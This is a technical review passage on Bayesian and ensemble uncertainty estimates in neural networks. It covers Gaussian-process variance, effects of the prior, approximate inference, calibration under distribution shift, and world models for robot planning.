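Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each set of weights by the probability those weights give to the recorded outcomes. If a weight doesn't affect any of the predictions for the records, changing it doesn't change the probability of those outcomes. Its posterior then equals its prior, provided the prior treats it as independent of the other weights. Similarly, where the records don't constrain the predictions, the spread of those predictions comes entirely from the prior the designer chose. Whether Bayesian uncertainty rises where a model is wrong therefore depends on the prior over functions, which describes how likely the architecture and the weight prior together make each input-output rule before any data arrive.

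Every practical Bayesian network uses an approximate posterior, which may contribute to poor uncertainty estimates. Cases that can be solved exactly show how much of the problem would remain without the approximation.

### The Gaussian-process variance

A Gaussian process allows exact inference for regression. With kernel $k$, training inputs $X$ and noise variance $\sigma_n^2$, its posterior variance at a new input $x$ is

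$$v(x) = k(x,x) - k(x,X)\,\big[K(X,X)+\sigma_n^2 I\big]^{-1} k(X,x).$$

The first term is the prior variance at $x$, and the second is the amount the records remove. As with the very wide ensembles above, the formula doesn't include the recorded outcomes, so with a fixed kernel an engineer could compute the uncertainty at every input before measuring any outcomes.

Take the squared-exponential kernel with length scale 1, $k(x,x')=\exp(-(x-x')^2/2)$, and one noise-free observation at $x=0$. The formula reduces to

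$$v(x) = 1-e^{-x^2}.$$

The variance is zero at the observation and approaches 1 within a few length scales. Now suppose the observed value is 0, and the true function stays at 0 until $x=0.05$ and then drops to −5. The posterior mean is 0 everywhere, so beyond the drop the error is always 5:

| $x$ | Posterior standard deviation | Error | Error in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 5 | 50 |
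| 0.5 | 0.47 | 5 | 11 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 5 | 6 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 5 | 5 |

The overconfidence is worst just past the drop, where the query is close to the data and the kernel treats nearby points as similar. Robots meet such sudden changes whenever a foot touches the ground or a wheel leaves an edge. Farther away, the variance levels off at its prior value, which is also too small here because the prior was set for values of around 1.

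In practice, engineers usually tune the length scale and amplitude to the outcomes, so the outcomes do influence the variance. But the standard kernels use one length scale for the whole space. If outcomes change sharply in one region of the data, the model becomes less certain everywhere. Sharp changes outside the data don't affect its uncertainty.

The problem here comes from the prior, which makes smooth functions likely and steep cliffs very unlikely, and not from exact inference. The result is only as accurate as that assumption.

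### A wrong model whose uncertainty widens

The cliff was improbable under the prior, but a prior that excludes the truth altogether is worse. Suppose the true relation is $y=x^2$ and the data are $n$ measurements of $y$ at inputs spread evenly over $[-1,1]$, with noise of standard deviation 0.1. The model is a straight line with a flat prior on its slope and intercept. The noise level is known, and the posterior can be computed exactly.

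By symmetry the best line is horizontal, at a height of about $1/3$. The posterior standard deviation of the line at $x$ is

$$0.1\sqrt{\frac{1+3x^2}{n}}.$$

At $x=3$ the line predicts 0.33 and the true value is 9, so the error is about 8.67. The standard deviation there is $0.1\sqrt{28/n}$, which is 0.053 with 100 records and 0.0053 with 10,000.

The posterior's band is about five times wider at $x=3$ than at $x=0$, which correctly ranks the two points by error. But the band is still far too narrow at $x=3$, where the error is about 164 standard deviations with 100 records and about 1,640 with 10,000. More data from the same range shrink the band without reducing the error, so a penalty multiplier tuned on the smaller dataset would be ten times too small for the larger one.

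Letting the model estimate the noise helps somewhat, because the estimate includes the line's bias and rises to about 0.31. With 100 records, the line's uncertainty at $x=3$ would then be 0.17, and the error would still be about 52 times larger.

The safety bound of Bengio and colleagues requires the true theory to have a nonzero prior probability, so it would not apply here. A family of straight lines gives $y=x^2$ a prior probability of zero, so its posterior probability stays at zero even with more data and exact computation.

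### The priors that come with neural networks

Neural networks can fit nonlinear functions, so they avoid this failure within the range of the data. Outside that range, whether they avoid it depends on the architecture. D'Angelo and Henning (2021), in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*, studied this dependence in the limit of infinitely wide layers, where a Bayesian network with suitably scaled weights becomes a Gaussian process. The kernel of this process is known for each type of unit, so they could compute the posterior exactly and rule out approximation as the cause of their results.

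D'Angelo and Henning's main test problem had two-dimensional inputs drawn from two clusters. With a squared-exponential kernel, the posterior standard deviation was low on the clusters and high elsewhere. They explain this by writing the variance as a constant minus a weighted sum of the kernel's values at the training points. This sum resembles a standard estimate of data density, so the variance tends to be high where data are scarce.

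The kernel of a network with rectified linear units (ReLUs, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones unchanged) gave a map that followed the clusters much less well. Part of the reason is that its prior variance is not constant. For one input and one hidden layer, setting $x=x'$ in their kernel formula gives

$$k(x,x)=\sigma_b^2+\tfrac12\sigma_w^2\big(\sigma_b^2+\sigma_w^2x^2\big),$$

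where $\sigma_b^2$ and $\sigma_w^2$ set the prior variance of the biases and weights. This grows with distance from the input zero, wherever the records happen to lie. The prior standard deviation therefore grows about in proportion to $|x|$ far out. If the true response grows with the square of speed, as air drag does, the error eventually exceeds any fixed multiple of that standard deviation.

Networks with cosine units, by contrast, behaved almost like the squared-exponential kernel. D'Angelo and Henning then checked networks of finite width with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), a slow sampling method whose draws approach the exact posterior if it runs long enough. The uncertainty resembled that of the infinite-width limit even at moderate widths. In another test, they changed only the scale of the weight prior and got two posteriors that both fitted the data well but had very different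 uncertainty away from the data. So we can't tell from a good fit which prior a planner needs.

They repeated the exact computation on images of handwritten digits, training on 1,000 images of two digits at a time. The most uncertain digit in the test set had a much higher standard deviation than the least uncertain picture of clothing. This compares only extremes, so it shows only that the ranges overlap. An earlier workshop version, *Are Bayesian neural networks intrinsically good at out-of-distribution detection?* (Henning, D'Angelo and Grewe, 2021), describes its experiments as limited to low-dimensional problems.

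D'Angelo and Henning also give a thought experiment that doesn't involve a neural network. Suppose the model family contains only two functions, $g$ and $h$, which differ everywhere, and $g$ is true. Enough data will rule out $h$, leaving no uncertainty, even far from the data. This shows that Bayesian inference doesn't imply high uncertainty on unfamiliar inputs, although the certainty is justified here. If the truth were instead a third function that matches $g$ on the data but differs elsewhere, the posterior would be the same, and it would show no uncertainty even where its predictions were wrong.

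These experiments test for novelty rather than error, and an example with periodic data shows the difference. A kernel that assumes periodicity had a mean squared test error of 0.014, against 0.029 for the squared-exponential kernel, although the spread across runs was large. The periodic model also stayed confident far outside the data. If the pattern continues there, that confidence is justified, and the squared-exponential model's high uncertainty would wrongly deter a planner. If the pattern stops, only the squared-exponential model is uncertain where its predictions may fail. D'Angelo and Henning describe this as a trade-off between generalising well and being uncertain on unfamiliar inputs. The data can't settle which choice is right outside the range they cover.

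### Nearly exact posteriors on altered images

Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) made the largest attempt at near-exact inference for networks of practical design in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*. They ran HMC on 512 specialised processors. For CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, the run took as much computation as more than 60 million passes through the data in ordinary training. On test images similar to the training data, the resulting networks were more accurate than a deep ensemble of 50 networks.

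They also tested whether low confidence could pick out images from other datasets. The score was the probability that a random unfamiliar image gets a higher uncertainty than a random familiar one, so 0.5 is chance. On CIFAR-100, photographs of other kinds of object, HMC scored 0.857 and the deep ensemble 0.853. On photographs of house numbers, HMC scored 0.881 and the ensemble 0.853. A specialised method based on distances between the network's internal features scored 0.882 on CIFAR-100 and 0.991 on the house numbers. The test used the confidence of the averaged prediction, so it mixes epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. Still, getting closer to the true posterior took enormous effort and improved detection only slightly, which suggests that crude approximation is not the main limit on ensembles in this task.

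Surprisingly, HMC had the worst accuracy of all the methods compared when familiar images were corrupted with noise, blur and similar effects. Under the strongest pixelation, it classified 44% of images correctly, against 69% for a single network trained in the ordinary way, even though HMC was more than five percentage points better on clean images.

Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021), in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, traced the failure to inputs that never vary in training. In MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the corner pixels are always black, with value zero. The first-layer weights attached to them are always multiplied by zero, so the data don't constrain these weights and their posterior equals their prior. When noise brightens a corner at test time, each sampled network multiplies those pixels by random weights and passes the result to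 the next layer. Ordinary training with weight decay pushes these weights to zero, so brightening the corner doesn't affect the network's output.

They prove that the same holds for any linear combination of inputs that stays constant in the training data, and they extend the result to convolutional layers, where the relevant inputs are small image patches. To test this, they added noise to MNIST images along the 50 directions in which the training data varied least. The Bayesian average lost accuracy, while the ordinary network lost hardly any. The two were similarly robust to noise along the 50 directions of greatest variation.

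This behavior of exact inference under a common prior is a fault in image classification, but it may help a planner. In the earlier example, a robot's load is zero in every record. A posterior with an independent prior keeps the effect of load random, so its samples disagree as soon as a plan adds a load. Strong weight decay would instead make every ensemble member ignore load. Ignoring an unseen input helps on the corrupted images because a bright corner doesn't change which digit is drawn, but a load does change how a robot moves. The accuracy results therefore show that a Bayesian posterior's average prediction can become useless in unseen directions, not that the posterior would mislead a planner through false agreement. The useless average is tolerable if the planner detects the disagreement and avoids those directions.

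Izmailov and colleagues propose a prior called EmpCov, which makes the first-layer weights nearly zero along directions in which the training inputs hardly vary. This prior made the Bayesian networks competitive with deep ensembles on corrupted images, though they still did worse than a single ordinary network on images with reduced contrast. In the robot example, it would suppress the uncertainty about load that a planner needs. Both priors are reasonable, but they make opposite assumptions about whether an input that never varied in training matters.

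"Nearly exact" also needs a qualification. Izmailov and colleagues compared independent HMC runs and found close agreement for about 91% of the predicted probabilities on CIFAR-10, but poorer agreement for some individual weights. *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Need To Be Fully Stochastic?* (2022) reanalysed their samples and found that the accuracy of separate runs differed by up to 8% on certain corruptions. The runs agree less where the data constrain the predictions less. Precise figures for these posteriors away from the data therefore deserve some doubt, although the differences between runs are too small to explain a 25-point gap on their own, and the weight-level explanation is proved separately.

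### Faults that approximation adds

HMC is far too slow for most world models, so practitioners use faster methods. Mean-field variational inference gives every weight an independent Gaussian distribution and adjusts these distributions to resemble the posterior. Monte Carlo dropout switches off random units at prediction time and treats the varying outputs as posterior samples. Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019) proved in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* that both methods can fail to produce higher uncertainty in a gap in the data.

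Their theorems concern ReLU networks with one hidden layer. Let $p$ and $q$ be two inputs on opposite sides of the origin, on a line through it, and let $r$ lie between them and closer to the origin than either. Under any mean-field distribution,

$$\operatorname{Var} f(r)\le \operatorname{Var} f(p)+\operatorname{Var} f(q).$$

If the standard deviation is 0.1 at both $p$ and $q$, it can be at most 0.14 at $r$, however far apart $p$ and $q$ are. For dropout that leaves the inputs intact, the variance is a convex function of the input, so between $p$ and $q$ it can't exceed the larger of its values at those two points. In the example, this limits the standard deviation to 0.1.

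The reason is easiest to see for dropout. With the first layer fixed, the output is a weighted sum of hidden units, and dropout makes the weights independent. The output variance is then a sum of squared unit activations with positive coefficients. Each squared activation is convex in the input, so the variance is too, and it cannot be large between two clusters of data if it is small at both. In an exact posterior, the weights are correlated, and negative correlations make that pattern possible.

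Foong and colleagues confirmed that the exact posterior widens in the gap between two clusters of data points. HMC with 50 hidden units and the infinite-width Gaussian process gave almost identical results, with markedly more uncertainty in the gap. The mean-field and dropout approximations were as confident there as on the data. With either approximation, a robot whose data covered only slow and fast driving would be overconfident at medium speeds.

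Deeper networks don't have this mathematical limitation. With two hidden layers, both methods can provably represent any continuous mean and variance functions as closely as desired. But training didn't find those solutions in the experiments, and both methods were often overconfident by a factor of ten in the gap at every depth tried. Even when training started from a solution with the right uncertainty, optimising the usual objective destroyed it. *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2022) interprets the same theorems more optimistically and shows a three-layer mean-field network with considerable uncertainty in a gap, although less than HMC gives.

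Foong and colleagues tested how uncertainty estimates affect decisions, using 14-dimensional measurements of ship engines. Each method started with five records and selected 50 more points to label, one at a time, always choosing the point where its uncertainty was highest. They compared the final prediction error with the error from choosing points at random. A model that always predicted the average would have an error of about 1.

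| Method | Hidden layers | Error, points chosen by uncertainty | Error, random points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite-width Gaussian process | 1 | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| Mean-field | 1 | 0.94 | 0.15 |
| Dropout | 1 | 0.69 | 0.22 |
| Infinite-width Gaussian process | 4 | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| Mean-field | 4 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Dropout | 4 | 0.45 | 0.47 |

Exact inference under the network's own prior cut the error to about a third. Under the same prior, the approximations did worse than chance with one layer and no better than chance with four. The mean-field network never sampled from several of the clusters near the centre of the data. This is the section's clearest evidence that an approximation can ruin uncertainty that the exact model would have got right.

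*Is MC Dropout Bayesian?* (2021) argues that dropout changes the model, by adding a prior that favours switched-off units, rather than approximating a fixed model's posterior. It also argues that the spread dropout produces depends on a dropout rate the user chooses. Jiménez and colleagues found that Bayesian methods with richer approximate posteriors gave higher epistemic uncertainty when data were scarce, but they attribute this to the models' failure to learn the data rather than to a better estimate of variance. The estimates from every method they tested were still lower than the variance they measured by retraining on fresh datasets.

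### Uncertainty that shrinks as models grow

Fellaji and Pennerath (2024), in *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*, found lower epistemic uncertainty in larger image classifiers, although one would expect it to be higher because a larger model can fit the same data in more ways. They trained networks with two hidden layers, varying the number of units and training images, and measured epistemic uncertainty as mutual information, using either ten-member ensembles or 30 dropout samples. On MNIST, uncertainty fell as the networks grew. On CIFAR-10, it was low for large networks trained on few images, where it should have been highest. These networks were no less accurate than smaller ones trained on the same data.

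They then used the uncertainty of the CIFAR-10 networks to tell photographs of objects from photographs of house numbers. Detection was worse than chance for large networks trained on little data and for small networks trained on plenty. In both cases, the unfamiliar house-number images had *lower* epistemic uncertainty on average than the object images. Large networks trained on plenty of data, the setting closest to current practice, detected the house numbers well.

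Fellaji and Pennerath call this an issue of Bayesian neural networks in their subtitle, but they tested no near-exact posterior. The infinite-width results above suggest that exact inference need not have the same fault, because the Gaussian-process limit keeps a positive variance away from the data at every depth tried. This comparison isn't conclusive, since those results are for regression and Fellaji and Pennerath studied classification.

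Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, reports a similar collapse in wider networks, including modern image models, and suggests that a large network may work internally like an ensemble of smaller ones. If each member averages $K$ independent sub-predictions, the variance between members falls by a factor of $K$, while any error common to all the sub-predictions stays the same. Kirsch demonstrates the effect by building ensembles whose members are themselves ensembles, and recovers some of the lost uncertainty by splitting large networks into diverse parts. This fits the finding of Dern and colleagues that disagreement can measure the effect of limited capacity. The collapse doesn't occur in every wide network, since the very wide ensembles of He and colleagues keep their starting differences. But it means a penalty tuned on a small world model may be too weak for a larger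 one with the same errors.

### Choosing a better prior

If the prior determines a network's predictions away from the data, the obvious response is to choose the prior deliberately. Several methods let a designer state a prior over functions, for example by specifying how quickly the dynamics may change, and then search for a prior over weights that produces it. D'Angelo and Henning discuss one of these, the ridgelet prior of Matsubara and colleagues, which can reproduce a chosen Gaussian process as the network grows, but only within a region fixed in advance. In their illustration, the sampled functions show the intended behaviour inside that region but not outside it.

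For images this is a severe restriction, because nobody can list all the unfamiliar images in advance. A robot arm is easier because its joints and motors have limits, so an engineer can at least define a box containing every reachable input. But covering that box takes many more sample points as the number of dimensions grows, and the engineer still has to know how abruptly the dynamics can change where nobody has measured them.

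A more limited fix reduces overconfidence far from the data. Along a straight line leading away from it, a ReLU classifier's output eventually grows in proportion to distance, so an ordinary network's confidence approaches 100%. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, showed that a Gaussian distribution over the weights, even over the last layer alone, makes confidence level off below 100%. This happens because the standard deviation of the output also grows in proportion to distance, so its ratio to the mean settles at a constant. The reduction in confidence can be slight. With two classes, confidence levels off at about 97.7% if the mean is two standard deviations from the boundary, and above 99.9999% if it is five.

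Their follow-up, *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (2021), adds a Gaussian process whose variance grows with the cube of the distance from the data. The standard deviation then outgrows the mean, so confidence between two classes falls towards 50%. This helps less in a world model that predicts continuous states, because a standard deviation that grows as distance to the power 1.5 still falls behind an error that grows with the square, as in the example of air drag. The guarantee also applies only far from the data, so it doesn't help with a cliff just beyond the last record, where a planner looking for small improvements on known behaviour is likely to arrive first.

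## Controlled tests of prediction under known shifts

When experimenters choose how the test data differ from the training data, they also know the right answers, so they can compare a model's error with its uncertainty on the same inputs. Most such tests use images, because it is easy to blur a photograph by a set amount without changing what it shows.

### Graded corruption of images

Most later work builds on *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* by Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019). They trained classifiers on clean images from CIFAR-10 and from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, then tested the classifiers on 16 kinds of corruption, such as blur and noise, at five intensities each. The methods included an ordinary single network, dropout, variational inference, deep ensembles of ten networks, and temperature scaling, which adjusts a trained network's confidence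 to match its accuracy on held-out clean data.

Their main measure of calibration sorts predictions into groups by confidence, then averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. A network that is 90% confident and right 60% of the time has a gap of 30 points.

As the corruption got stronger, accuracy fell and the calibration gap grew for every method. Ensembles had the highest accuracy and, under strong corruption, also the smallest gap. Five members gave most of the benefit, though increasing to 50 still helped a little. Ensembles also performed best on news articles and, at most levels of shift, on a dataset of advertising clicks. Variational inference was the most robust method on handwritten digits, but Ovadia and colleagues warn that rankings on that dataset do not carry over to others.

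The uncertainty of ensembles usually increased under these shifts, but not enough, and sometimes it hardly changed. When the digit classifiers were given images containing no digits, most methods still made confident predictions.

The result for temperature scaling matters most for a planner, because tuning a penalty on familiar data is a similar procedure. Temperature scaling worked well on clean and slightly corrupted images, but got much worse as the corruption increased. On the advertising data, where the shift came from replacing category labels at random, the rescaled network's probabilities were worse than the unscaled network's.

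These measurements are of the confidence of the averaged prediction, which depends on both the disagreement between ensemble members and each member's own uncertainty. They also come from classification tasks, whereas most world models predict continuous quantities.

### Regression under shift

Gustafsson, Danelljan and Schön (2023), in *How Reliable is Your Regression Model's Uncertainty Under Real-World Distribution Shifts?*, tested predictions of continuous values on twelve image datasets. Before the test, they adjusted each method's 90% prediction intervals by a fixed amount so that exactly 90% of held-out familiar cases fell inside. Apart from sampling noise, any loss of coverage on the test set therefore comes from the shift.

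One task was to count cells in synthetic microscope images. When training and test images came from the same distribution, all methods produced prediction intervals that contained the true count close to 90% of the time. In a second version, the training images contained 50 to 150 cells and the test images 1 to 200. Coverage then fell to about 59% for a five-member ensemble whose members also predicted noise.

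Coverage outside the training range was probably lower than that average. If the test counts are spread evenly, about half lie inside the training range. If the intervals still covered 90% of those, they covered only about 27% of the rest. A planner that moves into unfamiliar states would face coverage closer to 27%.

Gustafsson and colleagues also removed the middle of the training range instead of the ends. Coverage was slightly better than with the ends missing, but still well below 90%. They then built intermediate versions of the shift and found that coverage fell as the shift grew. I don't read this as proof that overconfidence gets worse with distance from the training range, because widening the test range also puts more test images outside the training range, which alone lowers average coverage.

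The shifts in real data gave a similar picture:

| Prediction task | Difference between training and test | Coverage by 90% intervals |
|---|---|---|
| Wealth from satellite images | Different African countries | 82–89% |
| Heart volume from ultrasound | Contracted hearts, then relaxed ones | 60–80% |
| Size of skin lesions | Austrian images, then Australian ones | At most about 82% |
| Area of cell nuclei in tissue | Different hospitals and staining | 55–70% for most methods |
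| Area of buildings from the air | American cities, then rural Europe | At most about 81% |

Ensembles did best overall on the real datasets, but none of the five methods reached 90% on any of them. Results improved relative to the other methods when the model could decline to predict on images whose internal features looked unfamiliar, but its remaining predictions were still overconfident in many cases.

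Coverage does not show whether the intervals failed to widen or widened too little. In *Robustness via Cross-Domain Ensembles*, Yeo, Kar and colleagues (2021) plotted uncertainty against error. Their networks predicted the shading of indoor scenes from photographs, which they distorted in eleven ways at five intensities. The deep ensemble's disagreement rose with error at first, then levelled off at a standard deviation of about 0.15 while the error kept rising.

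If a world model behaved this way, a penalty proportional to disagreement would be the same for a bad prediction and a terrible one. A hard cut-off below 0.15 could still work, because it would reject both. But the evidence is thin, because it covers one task and comes from researchers who were proposing a rival kind of ensemble, in which each member receives a differently processed version of the image.

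Yeo and colleagues also ran a test closer to planning. They followed the gradient of the error to find small pixel changes that did as much damage as possible. The ensemble's error on the shading task was 13% lower than a single network's under the weakest attack but 2% higher under the strongest, where averaging the members' predictions no longer helped. Yeo and colleagues do not report whether disagreement rose on the attacked images, so the ensemble might still have given a warning.

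### The dispute over why ensembles help

One explanation for the advantage of ensembles is that members trained from different random starts learn different accidental patterns in the data. When the data change, those patterns fail in different ways, so the members' predictions diverge and some of their errors cancel. If this is right, disagreement among members should be a good indicator of error.

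Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, provide the main evidence that ensemble members are different functions. They compared networks from independent training runs with variations around a single run, including checkpoints saved during training and random draws of weights near the final solution. The variations around one run often made similar predictions despite having quite different weights, whereas networks from independent runs made much less similar predictions.

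The difference grew as corruption increased. On photographs of house numbers, which the networks had never been trained to recognise, the divergence between independent runs was 0.384, against 0.034 to 0.155 for variations around one run. This is good evidence that random starts produce more variety than the less compute-intensive approximations, but it does not show which patterns each member relies on or how the divergence compares with the error.

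Fort and colleagues also worked out how often two networks would disagree if their mistakes were unrelated. With $C$ classes and accuracies $a$ and $a^*$, the rate is

$$a(1-a^*) + a^*(1-a) + (1-a)(1-a^*)\frac{C-2}{C-1}.$$

If two networks are each 90% accurate on ten classes and their errors are independent, the formula predicts that they will disagree on 18.9% of images. The independently trained networks disagreed less often than the formula predicts, so even they shared some errors on ordinary test images.

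Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) argue in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* that an ensemble mostly does what one larger network would do. They split an ensemble's uncertainty into the average uncertainty of its members and the disagreement between them. Disagreement was higher on shifted images, as expected. But when they compared familiar and shifted images with the same average member uncertainty, the difference in disagreement was at most a few percentage points or not statistically significant, across ten ensembles trained on CIFAR-10 and three trained on ImageNet.

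Disagreement therefore added almost no information about the shift beyond the members' own confidence. Under the shift, members were not much more likely to be individually confident but disagree with each other, which is the pattern that would expose confident mistakes.

They also measured how much each image's prediction improved over a single small network's, first with four such networks and then with one wider network of about the same overall quality as the four. The two sets of improvements correlated at 0.81 on familiar images and 0.76 on a newly collected test set. Ensembles were also no more robust than single networks. An ensemble did about as well on shifted images as a single network that matched it on familiar images, even when the ensemble mixed architectures.

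The earlier findings of Ovadia and colleagues seem to contradict those of Abe and colleagues, but the two may be compatible. Ovadia and colleagues doubled the number of filters in their single networks to check whether ensembles won merely by being larger, and the wider networks did no better than the narrow ones under medium and strong corruption. But a network of twice the width may still do worse than an ensemble of ten on clean images, and Abe and colleagues claim equality under shift only for models that perform equally on clean images. The two studies also used different measures. Abe and colleagues found that the calibration gap on familiar images hardly predicts the gap on shifted ones, so they could not test their claim on the measure Ovadia and colleagues used, and tested it on a related one instead.

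I think the two sides are mostly compatible. Independent ensemble members do disagree more as images become more unusual, but a better single network can still have the same advantage as the ensemble. For a planner, getting a warning matters more than where it comes from. A world model trained only to predict a mean doesn't estimate its own uncertainty, so disagreement between ensemble members may be the only signal available, even if it would be redundant for other kinds of models.

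Together, these findings have a more worrying implication. Calibration gaps grow under shift, so a given level of confidence goes with more error. Disagreement at a given level of individual confidence stays about the same. A given amount of disagreement should therefore also go with more error on shifted data than on familiar data, and a multiplier tuned on familiar data would be too small. This is an inference from separate experiments on classifiers, which did not measure it directly.

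### Counting members that are wrong together

Studies measure disagreement between ensemble members more often than they directly count shared mistakes. In *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers*, Hepburn, Zielke and Raulf (2025) counted how often pairs of members were both wrong on the same CIFAR-10 image, and whether they gave the same wrong answer.

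They built two kinds of ensemble. The first contained networks trained on the same half of the data from different random starts. For the second, they trained two copies of a network from one random start on different halves of the data, then took members from the straight line between the two sets of final weights. The loss stays low all along that line, which researchers call sharing a basin. The last column below is the number of shared wrong answers divided by the number of joint failures.

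| Network | How members differ | Same wrong answer | Different wrong answers | Joint failures with the same answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | Random start | 10.5% | 8.1% | 56% |
| ResNet | Position in one basin | 19.7% | 4.5% | 81% |
| VGG | Random start | 11.2% | 7.6% | 60% |
| VGG | Position in one basin | 19.6% | 4.3% | 82% |
| Fully connected | Random start | 18.5% | 20.6% | 47% |
| Fully connected | Position in one basin | 24.5% | 16.5% | 60% |

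When two ensemble members trained from different random starts were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 47% to 60% of the time. If their mistakes were unrelated and spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, that would happen 11% of the time. Some of this overlap is expected, since any two classifiers will tend to confuse classes that look alike, such as dogs and cats. Comparing the members' answers would still not reveal these shared errors.

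The comparison with one basin shows that a different random start produces real variety among members, even when the data are identical. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because members on a line between two networks are all mixtures of those two. Hepburn and colleagues also averaged the random-start figures over only two ensembles and used the ordinary test images. The counts don't show whether members share more or fewer of their mistakes as a shift gets stronger, which is what we most want to know.

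The basin result may matter more for current systems than for the small networks in the experiment. Hepburn and colleagues cite earlier work in which two copies trained further from the same pretrained weights ended up in the same basin. Anyone who builds an ensemble by fine-tuning one large pretrained model several times should therefore check how much the members differ, rather than assume the variety that Fort and colleagues found between networks trained from scratch.

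### When every member uses the same easy feature

Networks can also make the same mistakes because of the order in which they learn. Simplicity bias is a network's tendency to rely on the simplest feature that predicts the answer, even when others predict it equally well.

In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) trained networks on images made of two halves. One class had a handwritten zero above a photograph of a car, and the other had a handwritten one above a photograph of a truck. Either half was enough to identify the class, but the digit was far easier to learn. When they replaced the photographs with ones from random classes, accuracy barely changed. When they randomised the digits instead, accuracy fell to about chance, so the networks had learned almost nothing from the photographs. Shah and colleagues also report that ensembles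 can fail to fix this, because each member, though trained from scratch, learns the same easy feature.

The same problem could arise in a world model. Suppose every heavy crate in a warehouse robot's records is red. A network could infer weight from the way a crate moves when the robot touches it, but colour is an easier cue. If all five members learn to rely on colour, they will agree that a heavy blue crate is light, and retraining with a new random seed would not help. The planner will therefore detect no disagreement about a plan to lift the crate quickly.

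D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) report contrasting results in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They trained copies of the same model with different random seeds and chose tests that targeted particular weaknesses. Image classifiers that were almost equally accurate on the standard test set differed noticeably more on some corrupted images. Models that diagnose eye disease from retinal photographs performed about equally on images from familiar camera types but differed on images from a type absent from training. In these cases the seed affected what a network learned, so disagreement within an ensemble might have revealed the problem.

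Both results can hold because they involve different kinds of ambiguity in the data. If several features are about equally easy to learn, the random seed can determine which one a network relies on, and ensemble members will disagree when those features are no longer correlated. If one feature is much easier to learn than the rest, every member uses it. Disagreement would therefore be least informative about the shortcuts that are easiest to learn. But Shah and colleagues deliberately built an extreme case, and I don't know of a good estimate of how often a real robot's dynamics contain such a dominant shortcut.

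A spread in accuracy between seeds is also weaker evidence of independent errors than it seems. If one network is 80% accurate on stressed images and another is 70% accurate, the weaker one may still fail on every image that the stronger one gets wrong. One response is to use training methods that force ensemble members to rely on different features.

### From single predictions to rollouts

A model can handle a corrupted image by ignoring the damage, because the right answer is unchanged, but it has to predict something new when a robot drives faster than it ever has before. The cell-counting test with its missing range is closer to the robot's situation than blurred photographs are. *Shifts* (2021), a collection of datasets with real changes in distribution, is closer still because it includes weather and vehicle motion. But Gustafsson and colleagues point out that its evaluation covered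 only ensembles and did not measure calibration.

Even a perfect one-step test would not measure how errors accumulate when a model's predictions become its inputs. For example, suppose an ensemble predicts a position that changes by a known amount each step, and every member has a shared error of 0.01 per step plus a private error with a standard deviation of 0.01. After one step, the shared error equals the spread. After 100 steps, the shared error has grown to 1. If each member's private error stays the same at every step, the spread also grows to 1. If the private errors change independently from step to step, they partly cancel and the spread grows to only 0.1, a tenth of the shared error. A one-step test gives the same result in both cases.

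Real dynamics also affect how much the ensemble members disagree. In a stable system, their predictions may converge whether or not they are correct. In an unstable one, a tiny difference between predictions can grow until they differ widely. Neither effect occurs in a test where each image is independent of the others.

These tests also differ from planning in how inputs are chosen, because a planner's search selects for misleading inputs. Ovadia and colleagues fixed their list of corruptions before testing, and Gustafsson and colleagues took most of their real-data shifts from differences between places, such as countries or hospitals, so their averages describe inputs that nobody selected for being misleading. The attacked images in the study by Yeo and colleagues come closest to a planner's selection, and on those images the ensemble lost its accuracy advantage.

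## Measurements in models that predict physical states

The tests on images rarely used inputs chosen to mislead the model. Robot simulators allow a harder test, in which an experimenter takes a state and an action that a planner reached inside a learned model, loads both into the simulator, and compares the true next state with the prediction. The models in this section suit this comparison because they predict positions, velocities and joint angles, usually a few dozen numbers in all.

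### One kind of ensemble, several penalties

Many of these models follow the design of PETS (probabilistic ensembles with trajectory sampling), which Chua and colleagues introduced in 2018. As Lutter, Hasenclever and colleagues (2021) describe it in *Learning Dynamics Models for Model Predictive Agents*, each member predicts how the state will change over the next time step, as a normal distribution:

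$$s_{t+1}=s_t+\Delta t\,\big[\mu(s_t,a_t)+\sigma(s_t,a_t)\,\xi\big],\qquad \xi\sim\mathcal N(0,1).$$

Training uses the same likelihood loss as other deep ensembles, but keeps $\sigma$ between a lower and an upper limit. The planner rolls out each candidate plan with the ensemble members and averages the rewards they predict.

PETS therefore doesn't penalise disagreement, and averaging does not reduce an overestimate that all members share. Lutter and colleagues planned with such ensembles on five simulated bodies. Planning worked on four, although in a ball-in-cup task the planned ball could pass through the top of the cup. It failed on the fifth, a humanoid, where the planner found actions that left the body floating in mid-air. They also found that lower prediction error did not reliably lead to better plans, which is a reason for caution about every measurement of state error below.

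MOPO and MOReL start from the same kind of ensemble and add penalties:

$$u_{\text{MOPO}}=\max_i\lVert\sigma_i(s,a)\rVert,\qquad u_{\text{MOReL}}=\max_{i,j}\lVert\mu_i(s,a)-\mu_j(s,a)\rVert.$$

Lu and colleagues compared these with the ensemble standard deviation, which is the square root of the pooled variance that Lakshminarayanan and colleagues use. It includes predicted noise as well as disagreement among the ensemble members.

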